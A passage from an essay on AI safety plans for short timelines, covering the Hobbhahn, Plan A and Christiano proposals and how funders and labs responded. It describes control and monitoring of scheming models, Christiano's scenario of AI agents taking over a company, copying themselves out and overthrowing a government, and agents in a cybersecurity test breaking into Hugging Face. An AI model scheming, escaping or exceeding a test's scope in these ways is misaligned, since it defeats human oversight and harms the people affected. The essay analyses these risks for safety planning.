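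Layer 2 contains improvements to current alignment training, fundamental research, openness about safety plans and a culture that puts safety first. The fundamental research includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AIs that outperform their supervisors. Hobbhahn wanted this research to continue, but thought that solving the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left. None of these methods seemed likely to become strong enough in time for a lab to rely on it alone. Hobbhahn also wondered whether researchers should write a hundred project proposals for AIs to carry out later, an idea close to Nesov's case for handing unfinished theory to AI.

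The weakest assumption is that the lab will accept burdens for the sake of safety. Hobbhahn acknowledged that a lab which refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse the extra burden of keeping reasoning readable. He thought the safety culture he wanted was probably impossible to build in time.

Many readers who replied liked the measures but questioned what the plan left out. One suggested calling it a short-timelines plan for a world in which governments don't get involved. A plan centred on governments would include demonstrating dangerous capabilities, briefing senior policymakers, preparing for emergencies and deciding what trailing labs should do if one lab pulled far ahead. This reader thought the US government's reaction was too uncertain to rule out its involvement, because it had taken up other security issues very suddenly, as it did after the attacks of 11 September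 2001.

Another reader asked what would stop someone else from building an unsafe AI after the careful lab had built a safe one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after OpenAI did, probably without stealing the weights. According to another reply, SL4 security would not solve the problem either, because the most capable states could still steal the weights if they made it a top priority. These objections are hard to answer within Hobbhahn's assumptions, because the plan depends on the careful lab staying ahead for most of a year.

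Another reader complained that the plan barely covered alignment. Control can fail, and catching a model scheming helps only if the lab then stops using it, which it might not do under competitive pressure. The reader wanted more thought about which goals to train into a model, and favoured strict instruction-following over giving the model ethical values of its own.

One reader replied that Hobbhahn overstated how necessary each measure was. Taken literally, the plan implied that catastrophe was very likely if a lab kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it well but had no further control measures as a second line of defence. The reader thought such a lab would very likely avoid successful scheming. Hobbhahn agreed, and said it was more accurate to say that leaving out a measure would push the risk above what humanity should accept, a threshold far below certain catastrophe. This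 correction makes the plan easier to use, because if each measure reduces the risk by some amount, a lab with three months to spare can start with those that reduce it most per week of delay.

### From surviving the race to slowing it

Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop racing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for ending the race. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, explains that the plan is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the US makes only good choices, while other countries behave as the project would realistically expect.

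The central step is a joint US-China regime for regulating AI. Because few companies design or manufacture advanced chips, the two governments can control the supply of new ones. They trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous power needs of data centres, then move them to sites both sides can inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. From the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and put AIs of that level to work on alignment inside secure data centres. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them some ultimate powers, such as the final say on using nuclear weapons.

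The project rejects a much longer delay, partly because arms agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. A longer delay could also give a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips enough time to build a dangerous military AI with them, which the project thinks would take more than a decade.

Plan A is weakest on its first few years. It needs an American president to propose the deal and China to accept it. The project finds China's consent plausible because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Aschenbrenner also started from the premise that the US leads, but concluded that it should extend its lead. Even if both governments were willing, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop. Work begun in July 2026 would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028, yet the project now expects a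 superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Something else must therefore slow AI down first. Lifland and colleagues point to a companion proposal for pacing the leading US companies, and in November the project called for a pause or pacing.

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, also called for a pause in November. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the AI takeover scenario Christiano described in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A swarm of AI agents inside a company could take control of the company, copy itself onto outside computers and eventually overthrow the government. Christiano stressed that the 6-to-12-month timing was highly uncertain.

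Christiano also considered the labs' security so poor that a rival state could steal their weights and algorithms. Development would then be hard to stop, even if a model turned out to be uncontrollable. He wanted the labs to pause certain kinds of algorithmic progress until their security was much better. If he is right, the labs are far from the first of Hobbhahn's two minimum goals. Christiano was equally worried about using AI to solve alignment, which he saw as the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan. He expected things to go badly unless the AIs found a clever solution that people had missed.

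### Twelve months to make a difference

Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, drew conclusions for individual careers. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic. Jurkovic also argued that in a substantial share of cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during the takeoff, only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe.

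Jurkovic believes that most non-technical safety workers are doing things that won't pay off that soon, and should probably switch to one of three campaigns:

- persuading the labs to slow down without waiting for a government
- getting California to order a slowdown by law or executive order
- lobbying the federal government, if a sufficiently serious incident occurs in the next six months

The incident would have to be about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Technical experts outside the labs should measure AI progress and how labs use their compute, which would help prepare for a pause. Some researchers should still work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon.

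The advice depends on campaigners being able to win within a year. Moses (2026) looked into this in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* after reading Jurkovic's post. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, more than 13 months after Jurkovic wrote. Faster action requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or else a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses concluded that timely legislation was much harder but still possible, and gave high priority to binding pre-release safety requirements for models. A commenter replied that the next few models won't be the dangerous ones, so such rules would barely delay the training that leads to superintelligence.

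An executive order looks more promising on this schedule. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on embedded auditors and kill switches, among other measures. Ben AI Safety (2026), in *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, reports that the recommendations reached the governor's office on 18 November and included a cap on AI systems improving themselves. Ben AI Safety aims to turn them into law through phone calls to state legislators, rising from 50 by the start of December to 23,552 by the start of May. The target comes from a rough model of how messaging campaigns affect legislation. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, agrees that the opportunity is probably brief, but warns that grassroots organising and turning money into results both take time.

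Persuading the labs directly avoids waiting for legislatures, but it asks companies to give up revenue. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, the political organiser themayadecline (2026) argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be an ally once substantial limits on their power were at stake, and expects a struggle lasting decades. There are some signs that the labs might move sooner. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a framework for pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second essay calling for pacing, which also lists steps the company has taken on its own. An agreement that binds Anthropic's competitors would be much stronger evidence.

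Tadepalli disputes the forecast behind the advice. Like Davidson, Tadepalli treats the step from automated research to superintelligence as a separate question, and also finds the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported implausibly large. Tadepalli calculates that a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 98% of them than lose the AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total effect, since GPT-5.2 is itself useful, and it comes from a different company. But it is far enough below the speedups reported at Anthropic to make planning around 2027 alone look rash.

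Plans written for a short deadline can be hard to keep current because forecasts change. In late 2024, the original version of Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gave a median of 2027 for AGI and advised people to immediately try whatever they were planning to work up to. Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029 in February 2026, then back to about the end of 2027 in November. Someone who rebuilt their plans after each revision would have done so twice in nine months.

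### Testing each plan against both dates

Under a test Mowshowitz proposes, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it expects the crucial events in 2027 and has no fallback in case they come later.

| Plan | If superintelligence could arrive in 2027 | If it arrives years later |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast | Works only if a careful company has a lead of at least six months | Passes, because people can repeat the exercise with new facts |
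| Aschenbrenner's government project | Probably fails, with about a year left to set it up | Weak, because a longer race gives China time to catch up |
| Hobbhahn's two layers | Passes in part: monitoring can start now, but security is far behind | Passes in part: fundamental research continues, but the plan does little to involve governments |
| Plan A | Fails unless pacing in the US buys time first | Passes, with steps up to 2040 |
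| Christiano's pause | Passes if the labs agree within months | Passes if the pause can last or start again |
| Jurkovic's campaigns | Pass if they win an executive order or a deal between labs | Fail unless people return to slower work |

Mowshowitz had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concluded that people need more time. That favours a pause, which *Enough about AI timelines* recommends demanding no matter when AI arrives. But the timing of a pause matters. If agreements last only a decade or two, as the AI Futures Project fears, one signed in 2027 might collapse just as the most dangerous systems became possible.

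Jurkovic's advice fares worse if superintelligence arrives later. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between two researchers, one argues that the field already puts too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. A mass move to 12-month campaigns would add to the imbalance. Someone running an eight-year training programme who spent a year campaigning would finish it in 2035 instead of 2034, a modest delay in exchange for a real chance of a slowdown. The loss would be much greater if the programme closed and its staff scattered. People who switch could limit that loss by keeping a small team in place and agreeing now on a date to return if superintelligence has not arrived.

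## How organisations acted on short timelines

Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, has one team working on what to do if transformative AI comes within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates. The organisation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has made AI grants since 2015, so its record is long enough to compare what its staff expected with what they funded.

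### From PhD fellowships to a short-timelines team

Holden Karnofsky made the original case for these grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that estimate and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He relied less on surveys than on long conversations with three young researchers, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

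In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that twenty years was urgent for a philanthropist, because giving that helps a field grow often takes a very long time to pay off. He also thought transformative AI might be more than a century away, so he preferred work that would help in many scenarios, such as fellowships, academic centres and steady support for new institutions. In 2016, acting urgently therefore meant building a field slowly, and the two conflicted only when people began to expect transformative AI in less time than it takes to train a researcher.

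The Open Phil AI Fellowship dates from the slower period. It offered PhD students up to five years of support, including tuition and $40,000 a year to live on (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). A student who started in 2022 could have drawn on it until 2027. Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to become a community that met once or twice a year. Some of the benefit came before five years had passed. Collin Burns, who joined in 2021 as an incoming PhD student at Berkeley, was working on the alignment of superhuman AI at OpenAI by 2023.

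Meanwhile, forecast timelines were getting shorter. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20 years, from about 15% to 35%.

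Cotra revised the forecast mainly because she came to think that AI would transform the world once it could automate AI research, rather than science in general as she had assumed. If people need ten more years of research to build an AI scientist, and AI makes their research ten times as fast, they will need only one year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the 2020 forecast, says that it anticipated the AI boom but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

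People disagree about whether the long median held back urgent work. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been too long and had determined what it funded. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought grants from Open Philanthropy. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying that decisions would rest on roughly Cotra's view, and he asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

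According to one reply, most of the AI safety money had gone to scenarios where transformative AI arrives in under 30 years, because many staff thought they could achieve more there. This was the writer's impression, not a count of grants. According to another, colleagues had built the basic model for a report on fast takeoff by December 2021, well before ChatGPT, although the report came out afterwards. Cotra's median forecast can't show which timelines guided spending, because a funder that weights each scenario's probability by how much difference it could make there can expect transformative AI in 2050 and still spend most of its money on earlier dates.

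The recent growth in spending is easier to document. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, about as much as in the whole of 2025. The head of its AI programmes reports having shortened their own timelines because of AI's rapid progress, the spread of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the models. Coefficient Giving says it is also spending faster because it expects many new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. It is also spending much more on global health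 and farm animal welfare, so shorter AI timelines explain only part of the growth in its giving. They probably explain some of it, since AI's share has risen. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving grew by over 50% that year, while AI giving more than doubled.

The grants have become larger and quicker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Claire Zabel, who ran the field-building team from 2018 to 2024, now leads the short-timelines team, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Claire Zabel*.

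Coefficient Giving still funds work that is slow to pay off. Its field-building team remains, and was one of five teams in a 2026 hiring round that Coefficient Giving advertised with the warning that there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. The research group Epoch AI received $68 million for three years. The update's author thinks most of Coefficient Giving's work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Another funder, the Future of Life Institute, announces on its *Fellowships* page that it is pausing applications for autumn 2026 while staff reassess the programme's direction, though this may be unrelated to timelines.

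Grantmakers' time remained the main limit on speed even after organisations decided to hurry. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker in May 2026, reports that as timelines shortened, staff there put more effort into inventing projects and finding people to found them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed an open call for proposals. A reader objected that five existing organisations could each use another $10 million straight away. The grantmaker replied that some groups with funding gaps fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, while others were waiting for someone to investigate them.

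The shortage is partly a lack of experience. Coefficient Giving can hire generalists straight from university, but only as many as its experienced managers can take on, and managers take years to develop. An organisation that needs to move quickly in 2026 therefore depends on people trained earlier, when there was less urgency.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company setting a deadline. In July 2023 it gave a new Superalignment team four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, but the team lasted roughly ten months. The deadline was July 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, so the schedule may prove about right.

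OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after several members had left, including the co-leader Jan Leike. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, relaying a TechCrunch report, attributed the departures to the missing resources.

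The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured "to date". Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity and its total capacity had then tripled every year. The team's share would have fallen to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. A safety team that studies the newest models needs computing power that grows with the company's total.

This doesn't show whether four years was enough to solve the problem, since the team had barely a fifth of that time. The company proved unwilling to provide the resources it had promised, and Hobbhahn's plan for a lab in a hurry also assumes that willingness. Short timelines make such promises harder to keep. A company that expects superintelligence within a few years has a strong reason to fund a safety team, but it also has more profitable uses for every chip the team would need.

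### MIRI stops relying on alignment research

In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, after studying alignment for longer than almost anyone. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long period.

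Whether alignment research finishes in time depends on its speed as well as on when AI arrives. If alignment needs another 50 years of work, MIRI's old plan fails whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060. Yudkowsky has never had a high opinion of arguments about dates. In the 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy, he complained of people trading their timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Someone replied that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

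Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI set up a communications team and a technical governance team, and kept a much smaller programme of alignment research. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do work that required different skills. MIRI's charitable status also limits what it can do in Washington.

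The sums were small. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. In its December review, MIRI (2024) said it had reserves for about two more years. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt.

Governments have not agreed to halt AI development, but that is weak evidence against MIRI's decision to campaign for a halt. Its leaders never thought a halt was likely, but they thought campaigning for one was more likely to save people than the research they were giving up. The campaign is also an unusual response to short timelines because, if it succeeds, there will be decades for the slow theoretical work that MIRI used to do.

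### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

80,000 Hours mainly directs people, rather than money, towards problems. It built its reputation on comparing many problems a person might work on, from global poverty to pandemics. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its active effort into helping people work on AGI and leave its existing material on other problems online. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) justified the change by saying that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks. About 80% of new podcasts and other material would be about AGI.

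Many readers accepted the reasoning but disliked the consequences. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a newcomer, said the change might be justified but expressed concern that the organisation had consulted so little. Others worried about the effect on effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's time and money, from which much of the AI safety field grew. People often join it through causes easier to grasp, such as global health or animal welfare, and some later move to AI. A careers service that talks mostly about AGI might never reach them. One reader asked whether 80,000 Hours could have kept its reputation for neutrality if a separate organisation had handled AI careers. Another critic said 80,000 Hours was treating its original purpose, comparing problems, as finished.

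Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that every organisation has to pick an intermediate goal, since nobody can aim directly at "the good". Koehler's colleague Jess Binksmith said that the career guide would still help people whatever cause they chose, and that an open focus on AGI made the organisation's views clearer. Bowerman's side also conceded that the decision might be wrong and did not expect the whole movement to copy it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, had said it would keep to a broader approach.

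These replies address the concern about honesty better than the one about recruitment. The loss of recruits depends on how many people used to reach AI safety through advice on poverty or animals, and how many such people now find another way in. People put off by the change in 2025 would probably have needed several years to become useful, so losing them would matter little if transformative AI arrived in 2028 but could matter a great deal by 2040. Counting the readers 80,000 Hours places in AI jobs this year would not measure this loss.

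untanglerfish, a pseudonymous commenter, asked for a written commitment to return to the broader approach if short timelines proved wrong. The trigger might be a fall in AI investment below a stated sum, or AI's failure to reach a stated benchmark score by 2030. Such a rule would spare 80,000 Hours from changing course with every revised forecast.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, set out plans for cases where alignment proved fairly easy, very hard or practically impossible. In the worst case, the company would try to alert the world and help to stop dangerous development. That September, Anthropic adopted its original Responsible Scaling Policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as matching levels of AI capability with required safeguards. The policy bound the company to pause development and deployment if it could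 not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

This was a sensible way to plan when dates were uncertain, because the pause depended on capability and not on a forecast. By 2025 the company's expectations were much more definite, and Amodei was predicting what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre by about the start of 2027.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to stop if safety work fell behind. Its explanation was more about competitors than timelines. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive quoted in Semafor's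 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in one-sided commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with some outside review. Anthropic revised it three more times by the end of May. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

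In a securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, although METR had just reported a speed-up. Anthropic no longer promised to stop when it reached this threshold.

Critics charge that Anthropic has used the expectation of AI soon as a reason to race. Anthropic answers with the argument about careless competitors, which has some force. It would lose little by pausing for six months if it expected powerful AI in 2045, but if it expects such AI within a year, it could lose its place among the leading companies and any influence it has over how they behave. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and the shorter their timelines, the more convincing each will find it. Anthropic could have addressed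 the worry about unilateral action, while still committing itself to something, by pledging to pause whenever its main competitors also paused. Amodei has moved in that direction by calling for pacing, but the agreement he is asking for doesn't yet exist, and by abandoning its old pledge, Anthropic gave competitors one less reason to believe that it would keep a new one.
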